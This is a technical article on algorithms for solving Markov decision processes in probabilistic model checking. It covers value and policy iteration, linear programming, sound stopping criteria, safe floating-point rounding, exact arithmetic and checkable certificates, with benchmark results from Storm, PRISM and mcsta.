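Without discounting, value iteration can converge slowly when reaching an end state takes a long run of luck. Hartmanns and colleagues discuss a process with two chains of $n$ states, one ending in a win and the other in a loss, in which most moves have a one-half chance of going back to the start. The probability of winning is 1/2, but value iteration leaves the starting state's value at 0 until round $n$ and then raises it to only $2^{-n}$. The graph analysis does not help because the true value is neither 0 nor 1.

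Policy iteration can take exponentially long if it switches the action in only one state per round. Melekopoglou and Condon constructed MDPs with $N$ states on which one such version, started from a particular strategy, goes through $2^{N/2-2}$ strategies before it finds the best one. With 100 states that is about 280 trillion, although the first and last strategies differ in a single state. The example works with any discount factor. When Littman and colleagues wrote their paper, nobody knew whether switching all states at once could also take exponentially long. It can for undiscounted problems, and Hartmanns and colleagues cite a 2010 proof by Fearnley.

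Linear programming has long had polynomial-time algorithms, but until recently they were only weakly polynomial. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that a weakly polynomial algorithm can need more operations when the data takes more bits to write down. An MDP with the probability 0.1234567 could require more operations than one with 0.1, even if both have the same states and actions. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on the number of variables and inequalities.

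In February 2026, *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (Natura, 2026) still described whether linear programs have a strongly polynomial algorithm as an unsolved problem, the ninth on Stephen Smale's well-known list. OpenAI released such an algorithm on 24 November 2026, according to *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026). Littman and colleagues had already pointed out that a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs would give one for MDPs, so the question is now settled for MDPs too. Kalai also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic games with perfect information, which are like MDPs with a second player who chooses some of the actions and wants the opposite result.

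Another of the November results concerns the simplex method, the most popular way to solve linear programs. The textbook version moves from corner to corner of the region that the inequalities allow. OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture means that some regions have corners with no reasonably short route between them. Huiberts therefore concludes that the textbook version cannot solve every linear program in polynomial time.

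That obstacle does not arise for discounted MDPs. There, the simplex method moves between memoryless deterministic strategies by changing the action in one state at a time, so any strategy is at most $N$ moves from any other. The difficulty is choosing the right moves, as in Melekopoglou and Condon's example with 280 trillion strategies.

### Reading off a strategy

With discounting, extracting a strategy from the true values is easy. In each state, we pick an action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation. Without discounting, this method can produce a strategy that is far from optimal, even if every value is exactly right.

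In the game, the values of I, T and B are all 1. In state I, action t gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1 and b gives the value of B, which is also 1, so both actions look optimal. In B, t gives the value of I, which is 1, and b gives only 0.5, so t looks optimal. A program that breaks the tie in I in favour of b will return the strategy "b in I, t in B", which moves between I and B forever and reaches the goal with probability 0.

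Each of these two actions keeps the probability of winning at 1 if the player does something useful later, but together they postpone the useful step forever. Discounting removes the problem because a trip from I to B and back multiplies the value by $\gamma^2$, so b in I no longer ties with t. Zero-cost loops can cause the same error in undiscounted problems that minimise expected cost. Policy iteration can also make this error if it switches between tied actions, because it could then move from "always t" to the useless strategy in its last round.

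The usual repair is to choose, among the optimal actions, one that also makes progress towards the target:

1. Mark the target states.
2. Find an unmarked state with an optimal action that has a positive chance of leading to a marked state. Mark the state and record that action.
3. Repeat until every state with a positive value has a mark. In the states with value 0, any action will do.

In the game, state T gets its mark first. State I gets its mark next, with action t, which can lead to T. Action b isn't available there yet because B has no mark. B gets its mark last, with t, which leads to I. The resulting strategy is "always t", which wins with probability 1.

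The proof that this always works has two parts. First, from any state with a positive value, the recorded actions have some fixed minimum chance of reaching the target within $N$ steps, so with probability 1 a run eventually reaches the target or a value-0 state. Second, every recorded action is optimal, so the average value of the current state stays the same from step to step. Since the target is worth 1 and the value-0 states are worth 0, the fraction of runs that reach the target equals the value at the start.

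Value iteration can also record a good strategy as it runs, storing a new action for a state only when that action strictly raises the state's value. In the table of rounds above, state I gets action b in round 2 and t in round 3, while state B keeps b until t first gives a higher value in round 4. From then on, the recorded strategy is "always t". If value iteration starts from zero and stops early, the recorded strategy still reaches the target with at least the probability computed so far.

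Checking the returned strategy on its induced Markov chain would expose a wrongly broken tie.

### Which algorithm to use

Linear programming has the best worst-case complexity, but this is a poor guide to its performance on typical models. Hartmanns and colleagues compared the three families of algorithms in two independent model checkers, Storm and mcsta, using ten linear programming solvers. They tested only models that fit into memory.

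Their main collection has 80 problems. Of these, 50 come from a standard library of verification models, 18 are robots and similar agents moving on grids, and 12 have end components that complicate the calculation. The selection excluded problems that every algorithm solved within five seconds and problems that none solved within two minutes. In the comparison, each run had 15 minutes, four processor cores and 16 GB of memory. These are some of the results:

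| Method | Correct answers out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Value iteration with a proved error bound (two variants in Storm) | 77 |
| Plain value iteration (Storm) | 74 |
| Policy iteration, exact arithmetic, solving the model in parts (Storm) | 50 |
| Linear programming, Gurobi, a commercial solver (Storm) | 47 |
| Linear programming, HiGHS, an open-source solver (mcsta) | 38 |
| Value iteration, exact arithmetic (Storm) | 25 |
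| Linear programming, SoPlex, exact arithmetic (Storm) | 10 |

Plain value iteration was the fastest but gave five wrong answers in Storm. The variants with an error bound gave none there, and Hartmanns and colleagues recommend one of them, optimistic value iteration, as a sensible default. Linear programming almost always did worse, even with commercial solvers and careful tuning. The study did not include the new strongly polynomial algorithm, but Gurobi's existing polynomial-time method solved 42 of the 80 problems, fewer than the 47 its simplex method solved.

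The ranking changes on a separate set of 200 problems from a system that monitors risks while a machine is running. These models have many transitions back to the starting state, like the two chains above. Value iteration was clearly worse on them than policy iteration and linear programming, and many of its answers were wrong.

A few rounds of value iteration quickly produce a good first strategy, which policy iteration can then improve until it is optimal. This combination solved more problems than policy iteration alone, with both ordinary and exact arithmetic.

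Dividing the model into parts that a run can leave but never re-enter, and solving the last parts first, also tends to help. In the orchard game, these parts are tiny because fruit never returns to the trees and the raven never steps back. With this technique, exact policy iteration solved as many as 50 problems, up from 27. But it made Storm's plain value iteration more than 30 times slower on several problems. Even the search for states with value 0 and 1 slowed mcsta down on some problems.

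The order in which a program updates the states also affects its speed, because most implementations use each new value immediately instead of waiting for the next round. If we update B, then T, then I in the five-state game, the first round gives 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, which took two rounds before. The opposite order brings no gain in that round. On the 80 problems, a random order made value iteration two to eight times slower than Storm's default order, which begins with the states furthest from the start.

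Hartmanns and colleagues suggest trying a few configurations when a particular MDP takes too long to solve. A set of four, three based on value iteration and one on policy iteration, came close to the best available time on most of the 80 problems. They also advise against trusting small speed differences in published comparisons. When they repeated their experiments on other computers, it was not uncommon to find more than ten problems on which two algorithms differed by 30 per cent on one machine and hardly at all on another.

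## When solvers return wrong answers and how to bound the error

For years, model checkers stopped value iteration as soon as no value changed by more than a small threshold in one round. Without discounting, this rule can produce badly wrong answers.

### Stopping when the values barely change

Suppose a process has one undecided state. In each step, it stays there with probability 0.98, moves to the goal with probability 0.01 and moves to failure with probability 0.01. The two exits are equally likely, so the probability of reaching the goal is 0.5. After $k$ rounds, value iteration gives an estimate of $0.5\,(1 - 0.98^k)$.

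Suppose the threshold is 0.001. Round $k$ raises the value by $0.01 \times 0.98^{k-1}$, which first drops below 0.001 in round 115, so the program stops there and returns 0.451 instead of 0.5. Each increase is 0.98 times the one before, so the remaining increases add up to 49 times the latest one. A smaller threshold would reduce the error, but a user who doesn't know the factor of 49 can't tell by how much. If the two exits had probability 0.0005 each, the program would stop after one round and return 0.0005, although the true probability would still be 0.5.

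In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) found the same problem in two widely used tools, PRISM and Storm. On a small MDP whose true value is 0.75, both tools returned 0.7248 with a threshold of one in a million. Lowering the threshold to one in a hundred million gave 0.7497. In both cases, the error was more than 20,000 times the threshold.

These errors all go in the same direction, because value iteration starts from 0 and approaches the true value from below. Apart from rounding errors, its answer is a valid lower bound. A lower bound is enough to show that a robot reaches its goal with probability at least 0.4, but it is dangerous to use one to show that the probability of failure is below a limit. In the example above, the program would also report 0.451 for the probability of failure, and a user would wrongly conclude that it is below 0.46.

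According to Hartmanns's *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021), tools used this stopping rule for roughly a decade before Haddad and Monmege showed in 2014 that it doesn't guarantee the requested precision.

### Approaching the value from both sides

Interval iteration adds a second sequence that starts too high. It gives the value 1 to every state except those that the graph analysis has already found to have value 0, and applies the same Bellman updates. The updates keep the lower numbers below the true values and the upper numbers above them, so the truth always lies between the two. In the example, the sequences develop as follows:

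| Round | Lower | Upper | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 115 | 0.451 | 0.549 | 0.098 |
| 684 | 0.4999995 | 0.5000005 | just under 0.000001 |

The gap after $k$ rounds is $0.98^k$, so it takes 684 rounds to bring it below $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$. A program that returns the midpoint can stop when the gap is below $2\varepsilon$, after 650 rounds.

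*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes how two groups found this stopping rule independently. It contrasts the rule with the older method of calculating a sufficient number of rounds in advance, which cannot stop early when a model converges quickly. A user can also interrupt the computation at any time and still get a valid interval. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger, 2023) extends this property to two-player games.

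Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, prove a worst-case limit on the number of rounds. Let $\eta$ be the smallest transition probability in the model, and let $I$ be a number of steps within which every strategy has some chance of reaching a final state. The gap is at most $\varepsilon$ after

$$I \cdot \left\lceil \frac{\log \varepsilon}{\log(1-\eta^I)} \right\rceil$$

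rounds. For the example, $I = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, which gives 1,375 rounds, about twice as many as the process really needs. If every random step is a coin toss and $I$ is 20, the limit is about 290 million. Most models converge much faster than this limit suggests, but not all do. On the small MDP with value 0.75, interval iteration needed about 300,000 rounds to get the right answer. Hartmanns mentions a standard benchmark with only 41 states that takes seven million.

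A probability can't exceed 1, but an expected cost can be any size, so the upper sequence for an expected cost has no obvious starting point. In the example, the average number of steps before the process ends is 50. An upper sequence that started at 40 would climb towards 50 from below, so it would not give an upper bound. Baier and colleagues solved this in 2017 with graph-based algorithms that compute an upper bound on the average number of visits to each state. Multiplying each bound by the state's cost and adding the results gives a safe starting point.

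### Why waiting freezes the upper bound

Now suppose that the player in the undecided state can also wait, which means staying there with certainty. Waiting doesn't help, so the best probability is still 0.5, and the lower sequence rises exactly as before. But the first update of the upper sequence is

$$\max(0.01 + 0.98 \times 1,\; 1) = 1.$$

Every later update gives 1 again, because waiting carries over the previous upper bound, which was already 1. The gap between the bounds never falls below 0.5, so interval iteration never stops.

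The undecided state and its "wait" action form an end component, because a strategy can stay there forever. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2024) notes that the upper sequence can converge to the wrong values only if the model has end components.

The fix is to collapse each end component into a single state that keeps only the actions that can lead out of it. A player inside an end component can get from any of its states to any other with probability 1, so all its states have the same best value, and merging them doesn't change that value. In the example, this removes "wait" and leaves the original process.

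Two states in the five-state game illustrate this. Suppose, as in an earlier variation, that bad luck in T leads to failure, so the best probability of winning from I or B is 0.8. Since b leads from I to B and t leads from B to I, these states form an end component, and the upper sequence stays at 1 in both. Collapsing them leaves one state with two actions: t from I, which leads to T with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to the merged state, and b from B, which wins half the time. The upper sequence now falls towards 0.8, and its error eventually shrinks by a tenth each round.

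A strategy for the collapsed model has to be translated back to the original model. For example, if it leaves the merged state through t from I, a player in B must first go to I. In every state of the end component, the translated strategy heads for the chosen exit, which also rules out the useless strategy of moving between I and B forever.

Minimum probabilities can be computed without considering the exits of end components. If an end component contains no target state, a strategy can avoid the target by staying there, so the graph analysis gives all its states the value 0.

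### Faster ways to get an upper bound

Sound value iteration also computes two numbers for each state $s$: the probability $p_k(s)$ of reaching the goal within $k$ steps, and the probability $r_k(s)$ of still being undecided after $k$ steps. Only the outcome of the undecided runs is left to estimate.

For a Markov chain, Quatmann and Katoen derive this estimate from the numbers already computed. Let $u$ be the highest true value of any undecided state, and suppose that state $m$ has this value. A run from $m$ either reaches the goal within $k$ steps, or is still undecided and then has at most the value $u$, or has failed. So $u \le p_k(m) + r_k(m)\,u$, which rearranges to

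$$u \le \frac{p_k(m)}{1 - r_k(m)}.$$

The identity of state $m$ is unknown, so the program uses the largest such fraction over all undecided states as an upper bound. The smallest fraction gives a lower bound in the same way.

One step is enough in the example, where $p_1 = 0.01$ and $r_1 = 0.98$. The only fraction is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, so the upper and lower bounds on the probability of reaching the goal are both 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.5. In larger models, the fractions differ between states and the bounds take longer to meet. Quatmann and Katoen extended the method to MDPs and expected rewards, and measured an average speed-up of about 20 per cent over interval iteration on practical benchmarks.

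Optimistic value iteration makes use of the fact that the naive method is usually close to the truth when it stops. The procedure in *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) is roughly as follows:

1. Run ordinary value iteration from 0 until the naive rule stops it.
2. Guess an upper bound by adding a small amount to each value.
3. Apply Bellman updates to the guess. If an update raises none of the values, the guess is a proved upper bound.
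4. If the updates raise all the values, or if the guess falls below the lower sequence, reject it and return to step 1 with a smaller threshold.

Step 3 is correct because the lower sequence starts at 0, below the guess, and updates preserve this order. If an update doesn't raise the guess, the lower sequence stays below it. The true values are the limit of the lower sequence, so they can't exceed the guess either.

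In the example, suppose the naive rule has stopped at 0.451 and the program guesses 0.461. One update raises the guess to 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.461 = 0.46178, so the program rejects it. Once the lower sequence has reached 0.495, the guess is 0.505 and the update lowers it to 0.5049, which proves the true value is between 0.495 and 0.505.

Hartmanns and colleagues found no clear winner among the sound methods. Storm's versions of optimistic and interval iteration, which tied for first place in the previous section's table, were each faster on some problems. Switching from Storm to mcsta changed running times about as much as switching algorithms. The researchers suggest that earlier reports of a clear advantage over interval iteration may have come from inefficient implementations or the choice of benchmarks.

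A proof that an algorithm is correct doesn't rule out bugs in the program that implements it. In mcsta, optimistic iteration returned 2 wrong answers, sound iteration 13 and interval iteration 12. The researchers attribute these at least partly to bugs in the code that collapses end components. Kohlen and colleagues also report an omission in the published pseudocode of sound value iteration that affects only one of 78 benchmark models. Such errors are one reason Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, want solvers to provide evidence that a separate program can check.

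### A family of MDPs that misleads most solvers

Policy iteration and linear programming give exact answers in theory. To test them in practice, Hartmanns and colleagues extended the process with two chains described in the previous section. From the start, a coin toss sends the player to a winning chain or a losing chain. In each chain state, the player has two options:

- **Move:** go one step forward with probability 1/2, otherwise return to the start.
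- **Jump:** go straight to the end of the game and win or lose with equal probability.

Jumping everywhere wins with probability 1/2. Jumping only from the last state of the losing chain, and moving everywhere else, is better and wins with probability 2/3. A player who wants to lose can do the reverse, which wins with probability 1/3. The length of the chains is set by $n$. With $n = 20$, each attempt from the start reaches the last state of either chain with probability 1 in 262,144, so the benefit of moving is nearly invisible in any one round.

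For $n = 20$, naive value iteration returned a minimum of 0.247 and a maximum of 0.500, instead of 1/3 and 2/3. The sound variants gave correct answers, but their running times became excessive as $n$ grew. Every floating-point implementation of policy iteration and linear programming also failed at some point. The table shows the largest $n$ at which each one was still within 0.01 of the truth, using default settings:

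| Method | Largest $n$ with correct answers |
|---|---|
| Linear programming with COPT, CPLEX or Gurobi | 18 |
| Policy iteration (Storm) | 20 |
| Linear programming with HiGHS or Mosek | 22 |
| Linear programming with GLPK | 24 |
| Linear programming with Glop | 25 |
| Linear programming with lp_solve | 28 |
| Linear programming with SoPlex, floating-point mode | 34 |

Beyond these limits, the usual answer was about 1/2 for both the minimum and the maximum, so a user would conclude that the player's choices make no difference. Glop and GLPK at first failed only on the maximum, then also on the minimum from $n = 29$ and $n = 52$ respectively.

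Linear programming solvers can return wrong answers because they tolerate small violations of the inequalities, by default up to one millionth in Gurobi and one ten-millionth in HiGHS. Suppose the start and all states of the losing chain have the value 1/2, and the values on the winning chain rise from $1/2 + 2^{-n}$ in its first state to 3/4 in its last. These values satisfy every inequality except the one requiring the start's value to be at least the average of the values of the two chains' first states. That average is $1/2 + 2^{-(n+1)}$, so the violation is $2^{-(n+1)}$. At $n = 19$, this is slightly less than one millionth, and Gurobi can accept 1/2 although the true value is 2/3.

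The experiments match this calculation. When Hartmanns and colleagues gave Gurobi and HiGHS the same tolerance, both failed at the same $n$. A tolerance of $10^{-4}$ gave correct answers up to $n = 12$, and $10^{-9}$, the smallest that Gurobi allows, gave correct answers up to $n = 28$. Each tenfold reduction in tolerance raises the limit by only about three states per chain, so no single tolerance is small enough for every model.

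On the main collection of 80 problems, Gurobi gave nine wrong answers and HiGHS gave eight with a tolerance of $10^{-3}$. Neither gave any at $10^{-9}$, though a few more runs hit the time limit. Tightening the tolerance didn't always reduce the number of errors, since HiGHS gave no wrong answers at $10^{-6}$ but two at $10^{-7}$.

The family is artificial, but processes that keep returning to the start also arise in practice. One example is computing a conditional probability, such as the probability of a collision given what a vehicle's sensors have reported. The established method builds a new MDP in which every run that can no longer match the reports returns to the start. If only one run in a million matches, the new MDP restarts about a million times before a run matches.

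Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026) avoid these loops in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*. For a trial value $\lambda$, they compute the largest difference between the probability of "collision and matching reports" and $\lambda$ times the probability of "matching reports". If the difference is positive, the highest conditional probability is greater than $\lambda$. The program then adjusts $\lambda$ and repeats the computation. This method was up to several orders of magnitude faster than the restart method, which suggests that reformulating a question can help more than switching solvers.

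### Policy iteration with an approximate evaluator

Policy iteration computes the value of each strategy it considers. Hartmanns and colleagues prove that even when these values are accurate to within $\varepsilon$, the final answer may not be.

In one instance of their counterexample, the start state has two actions. Action a leads to a gamble that wins with probability 0.1. Action b leads to a state c, from which the player wins with probability 0.01, loses with probability 0.01 and returns to the start with probability 0.98. Always choosing b wins with probability 0.5, so b is much better.

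Suppose policy iteration starts with a and its evaluator has an error of at most 0.01. Under a, the true value of c is 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.108. Within the permitted error, the evaluator may return this value correctly but return 0.11 for the gamble, whose true value is 0.1. Action b then looks slightly worse than a, so policy iteration stops and reports 0.11, although the best value is 0.5. The final error of 0.39 is 39 times the evaluator's.

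Switching to b once gains only 0.008, because the player soon returns to the start and chooses a again. The full benefit requires switching permanently. For any smaller $\varepsilon$, the same failure occurs if the probability of returning to the start is high enough.

One remedy is to evaluate each strategy with interval iteration and continue until the lower bound for one action is above the upper bounds for all the others. Another is to solve the equations exactly. In the tests on 80 problems, most evaluators without an error bound led to three to ten wrong answers. Optimistic value iteration and a direct method for solving the equations led to none, even though the direct method used floating-point numbers.

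### Rounding in a safe direction

Even sound algorithms usually use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. The common 64-bit format can represent 1/2 exactly but not 1/10, and any addition or multiplication may round its result.

Hartmanns tested whether solvers could determine if the probability of reaching a target in a small Markov chain is at most 1/2. The true probability is $1/2 + 10^{-18}$, so the correct answer is no. Storm returned yes, even when set to use a sound algorithm. PRISM's interval iteration returned the correct answer for an error tolerance of $\varepsilon \ge 10^{-11}$ but the wrong answer for tighter tolerances of $\varepsilon \le 10^{-12}$. The program mcsta returned the interval [0.5, 0.5], which excludes the true value. The exact modes of PRISM and Storm returned the correct answer.

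An error of $10^{-18}$ is harmless if the user wants a probability to within one millionth, but the yes-or-no answer is still wrong. In some models, rounding errors also grow as they pass from state to state. Hartmanns also found that none of the three tools checked whether the limit in the requirement fell inside the computed interval, in which case the correct answer is "unknown".

To make the interval reliable, Hartmanns rounds every operation on the lower sequence down and every operation on the upper sequence up. The model's probabilities are rounded the same way when they are converted, so 1/10 becomes a slightly smaller number for the lower sequence and a slightly larger one for the upper. The interval always contains the true value, but it may stay wider than the user requested.

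Running the first example on an imaginary computer with three decimal places shows why. When the lower value is 0.451, the next update is 0.45198, which rounds down to 0.451. When the upper value is 0.549, the next update is 0.54802, which rounds up to 0.549. Both values are now stuck, so the interval from 0.451 to 0.549 is correct but this computer can't narrow it further. The same thing happens with 64-bit numbers on a far smaller scale, so the program has to detect when the values stop changing and return the interval it has.

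How much safe rounding slows a solver depends on the hardware. Many processors have a single setting for the rounding direction, and changing it takes time. On an Intel laptop, changing it between the lower and upper update of every state roughly doubled the running time when the program changed the setting directly, and was much slower with the standard library function. Updating all the lower values and then all the upper ones is faster because it needs only two changes per round. Newer processors with the AVX-512 instructions can specify the direction for each operation, and on these, safe rounding added almost no running time.

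Kohlen and colleagues used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to prove that an implementation of interval iteration with safe rounding returns correct bounds. The proof covers the implementation down to the low-level code. It doesn't guarantee that the floating-point bounds will converge, but in tests on 49 problems with between one million and 100 million states, the bounds always came within one millionth of each other. The verified code was about as fast as unverified versions and used about 20 per cent more memory than mcsta's standard implementation. It still relied on unverified code to read the model and collapse its end components.

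### Exact arithmetic

Rounding errors disappear if a program stores every number as a fraction. In value iteration, however, these fractions quickly become long and slow to compute with. In the first example, the value after 684 rounds is a fraction whose denominator has 1,163 digits, although the true value is 1/2. Exact policy iteration avoids this growth by solving the equations directly. Here it would solve $x = 0.01 + 0.98x$ and get 1/2.

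On larger models, the fractions that arise while solving the equations can still become very long, and exact policy iteration solved far fewer of the 80 problems than the best sound floating-point methods. But without techniques for dividing up the model, it solved more problems than policy iteration with a sound floating-point evaluator. Hartmanns and colleagues suggest that rounding errors may have caused the floating-point version to make unnecessary switches. Z3, a linear programming solver that uses only exact arithmetic, solved just one problem.

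Some questions need exact arithmetic. If the probability of failure must be at most 0.5 and is exactly 0.5, the requirement holds. But an interval from 0.4999995 to 0.5000005 isn't enough to prove that it holds, and neither is any narrower interval that extends above 0.5.

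## Certificates that let others check the result

A solver based on a sound algorithm can still give wrong results because of bugs like those in mcsta. Chatterjee and colleagues also list optimisations that nobody has proved correct, rounding errors, and faults in outside software such as commercial linear programming solvers.

A certificate removes the need to trust most of this code. The solver returns extra data with its answer, and a separate program, the checker, uses the data to confirm the answer without searching for it again. A checker can be simple enough to prove correct, and a sceptical outsider can write another one. Competitions for software verifiers and for programs that solve logical formulas already use formally verified checkers.

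### Upper bounds take one update

Chatterjee and colleagues explain their certificates with a three-state MDP. State t is the target and z is a dead end. In state s, one action leads to z, back to s, or to t with probability 1/3 each, and the other leads straight to t. The claim to check is that the minimal probability of reaching t from s is exactly 1/2.

The certificate for an upper bound is a list of proposed values between 0 and 1, one for each state. The checker applies a single Bellman update to the list, using the minimum over actions for a minimal probability and the maximum for a maximal one. If the update raises none of the values, they are all upper bounds because, as in optimistic value iteration, the sequence that starts from 0 can never exceed them.

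Here the proposed values are 0 for z, 1/2 for s and 1 for t. The update of s gives

$$\min\left(\tfrac13\cdot 0+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac13\cdot 1,\; 1\right)=\tfrac12,$$

and the other two values don't change either. So the minimal probability from s is at most 1/2. A proposed value of 0.6 would also pass, because the update lowers it to 0.533. A value of 0.4 would fail, because the update raises it to 0.467.

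A failed check does not prove that a bound is false. Suppose we add a state u whose only action leads to s, and propose 0.5 for u and 0.6 for s. Both are true upper bounds, but the update raises the bound for u to 0.6, so the checker rejects the list.

### Lower bounds need proof of progress

The reverse test, that an update lowers none of the values, is not enough to prove a lower bound. If we propose 1 for all three states, the update returns 1 for each and the values pass the test, although the true values of z and s are 0 and 1/2. Updating the dead end z returns whatever value we proposed for it, because its only successor is itself.

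The certificate therefore includes a second number for each state, a rank, which limits the distance to the target. The target has rank 0. For a minimal probability, every action in a state of rank $k$ must have some chance of leading to a state of rank $k-1$ or lower. In symbols, the ranks $r$ must satisfy

$$r(s) \ge 1+\max_{a}\,\min_{s'} r(s')$$

outside the target, where $s'$ ranges over the possible successors under action $a$. A state may have infinite rank, but then its proposed value must be 0.

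In the example, s can have rank 1, since both of its actions can lead to t. The rank of z would have to exceed itself by at least 1, so it must be infinite, and the value of z must be 0. The test for s then becomes $x_s \le \min(\tfrac13 x_s+\tfrac13,\,1)$, which holds exactly when $x_s \le 1/2$. This makes 1/2 a lower bound, which together with the upper bound proves that the minimal probability is exactly 1/2.

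Ranks work because a run from a state of rank $k$ has at least some fixed positive chance of reaching the target within $k$ steps, whatever the strategy. With probability 1, a run therefore either reaches the target or eventually visits only states whose proposed value is 0. The average proposed value never falls from one step to the next, and in the long run only the runs that have reached the target contribute to it. So the start's proposed value is at most the probability of reaching the target.

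For a maximal probability, each state needs only one action that has a chance of leading to a lower rank and does not lower the proposed value. In the five-state game, the certificate that the player can win with probability 1 assigns the value 1 to states I, T and B, with ranks 2, 1 and 3. Action t justifies the rank in all three states, so the certificate also gives the reader a winning strategy, "always t". The useless strategy of moving between I and B cannot justify finite ranks, because each state would need a higher rank than the other.

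The checker can also use ranks to detect false solutions of the Bellman equations. In the variation of the game where bad luck in T leads to failure, the true value of I and B is 0.8, but 0.95 for both also solves the equations. At 0.95, action t in I gives 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.935 and b in B gives 0.5, both below the proposed value. The only actions that preserve 0.95 are the two that lead back and forth between I and B, so the checker finds no valid ranks and rejects the claim.

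| Claim about reachability | Test on the values | Condition on the ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum is at most $x$ | Update with the minimum raises no value | none |
| Maximum is at most $x$ | Update with the maximum raises no value | none |
| Minimum is at least $x$ | Update with the minimum lowers no value | every action can lead to a lower rank |
| Maximum is at least $x$ | Update with the maximum lowers no value | some action that preserves the value can lead to a lower rank |

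These certificates exist for every true bound in every finite MDP, including those with end components.

Expected costs work similarly, but there are two new ways for a wrong bound to pass. A run that never reaches the target has infinite cost, yet a proposed cost of 0 passes the upper-bound test in a state that loops forever at zero cost. Infinity passes the lower-bound test in every state except the target, because adding a cost to infinity changes nothing. Chatterjee and colleagues require a finite rank wherever the upper bound is finite. Where a lower bound is infinite, they require a different kind of rank, which shows that a run may never reach the target.

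A few sums are enough to check the earlier result that the player needs at least 14 steps on average to reach the goal. The proposed values for the expected number of steps are 14 from I, 4 from T, 15 from B, 0 from the goal and infinity from failure. In I, action t gives 1 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 14 = 14 and b gives 1 + 15 = 16, so the minimum is 14. In T the sum is 1 + 0.2 × 15 = 4, and in B the better action gives 1 + 14 = 15. The update leaves the values unchanged, so the same list serves for both the lower and upper bounds.

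### Getting certificates out of a solver

Exact policy iteration provides the values as a by-product, since an update leaves the true values unchanged. A graph search starting from the target provides the ranks.

Interval iteration should also provide certificates. In theory, its lower and upper bounds pass their respective tests in every round, but rounding errors in ordinary floating-point arithmetic can make them fail. Suppose a state leads to the target with probability 2/3 and to a dead end otherwise, and a computer that rounds to three decimal places gives 0.667 as the lower bound. A checker that uses exact fractions gets 2/3 from the update and rejects the certificate because 0.667 is greater than 2/3.

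Safe rounding, described in the previous section, repairs many certificates. Another remedy is smoothing, which replaces each value by a mixture of the old value and the updated one,

$$\gamma\,x+(1-\gamma)\,\mathcal B(x),$$

where $\mathcal B$ is the Bellman update and $\gamma$ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Smoothing makes the values keep moving strictly towards their limits, which leaves some room for rounding errors. Any list that passes the test for the smoothed update also passes the ordinary one. The price is slower convergence.

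### Certifying a benchmark collection

Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm and tested it on the 366 problems from the standard library of verification models for which Storm could build an explicit MDP within five minutes. They also included 71 models from other sources, because the library has no models with interesting end components. Each run had four processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 900 seconds. Storm had to certify a lower and an upper bound for every state, with a relative difference of at most one in a million, and then check the certificate with exact fractions.

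It succeeded on 396 of 447 problems, or 89 per cent, using either exact policy iteration or interval iteration with both remedies. (The two sources add up to only 437, so one of the published counts must be wrong.) Each method solved many problems that the other could not. All the certificates from exact policy iteration were valid, but many from plain interval iteration were not. The checks also exposed bugs in the new code during development.

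Exact policy iteration took at most twice as long with certificates as without them in most cases. Interval iteration typically took 1.5 to 4 times as long, partly because of the smoothing. Storm usually finished within a minute on MDPs with up to 100,000 states but usually ran out of time on those with more than ten million.

Users who rely on Storm's own check still have to trust Storm. The researchers therefore proved in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, that a valid certificate implies the claimed bounds, and generated a separate checker from the proof. This checker takes a few seconds for models with about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for a million. Adding this check to exact policy iteration with certificates roughly doubled the total running time, and some additional problems exceeded the time or memory limit.

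### What the checker takes on trust

The proof covers the step from an explicit MDP and a certificate to a bound. It doesn't cover the software that builds the MDP from a PRISM or JANI description, or the code that writes the MDP and the certificate to files and reads them. If Storm dropped one face of the die while building the MDP for the orchard game, the certificate could be valid for that MDP but not for the actual game.

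Reading files is also the main bottleneck of the verified checker. A new file format may help with both problems. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) describes a binary format for explicit models that PRISM, Storm and mcsta can all read and write. The format can store probabilities as exact fractions. In tests on 36 models, Storm loaded these files much faster than it loaded its older text format or rebuilt the models from their descriptions.

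A shared format also makes it easier to build a model with one tool and check it with another. This is useful because developers found many subtle differences in how their tools read and wrote models when they tested them against each other. The format doesn't yet store strategies or requirements, but it lets users attach arbitrary numbers to states, which is enough to store a list of values and ranks.

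### Farkas certificates

An older kind of certificate comes from linear programming. *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (Funke, Jantsch and Baier, 2019) uses Farkas' lemma, the theorem that whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution, a solution to a related system proves it.

For claims about all strategies, a Farkas certificate is again a list of state values that satisfy the Bellman inequalities. For claims that some strategy achieves a bound, the certificate is a flow, which gives the expected number of times the strategy takes each action in each state. In the three-state example, a strategy that always takes the first action in s takes it 1.5 times on average, because each attempt ends the process with probability 2/3. Each attempt reaches t with probability 1/3, so the probability of reaching t is 1.5 × 1/3 = 1/2. The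 checker only has to confirm that the flow out of s equals 1, for the start in s, plus the expected number of returns to s, and that the flow into t is at most 1/2.

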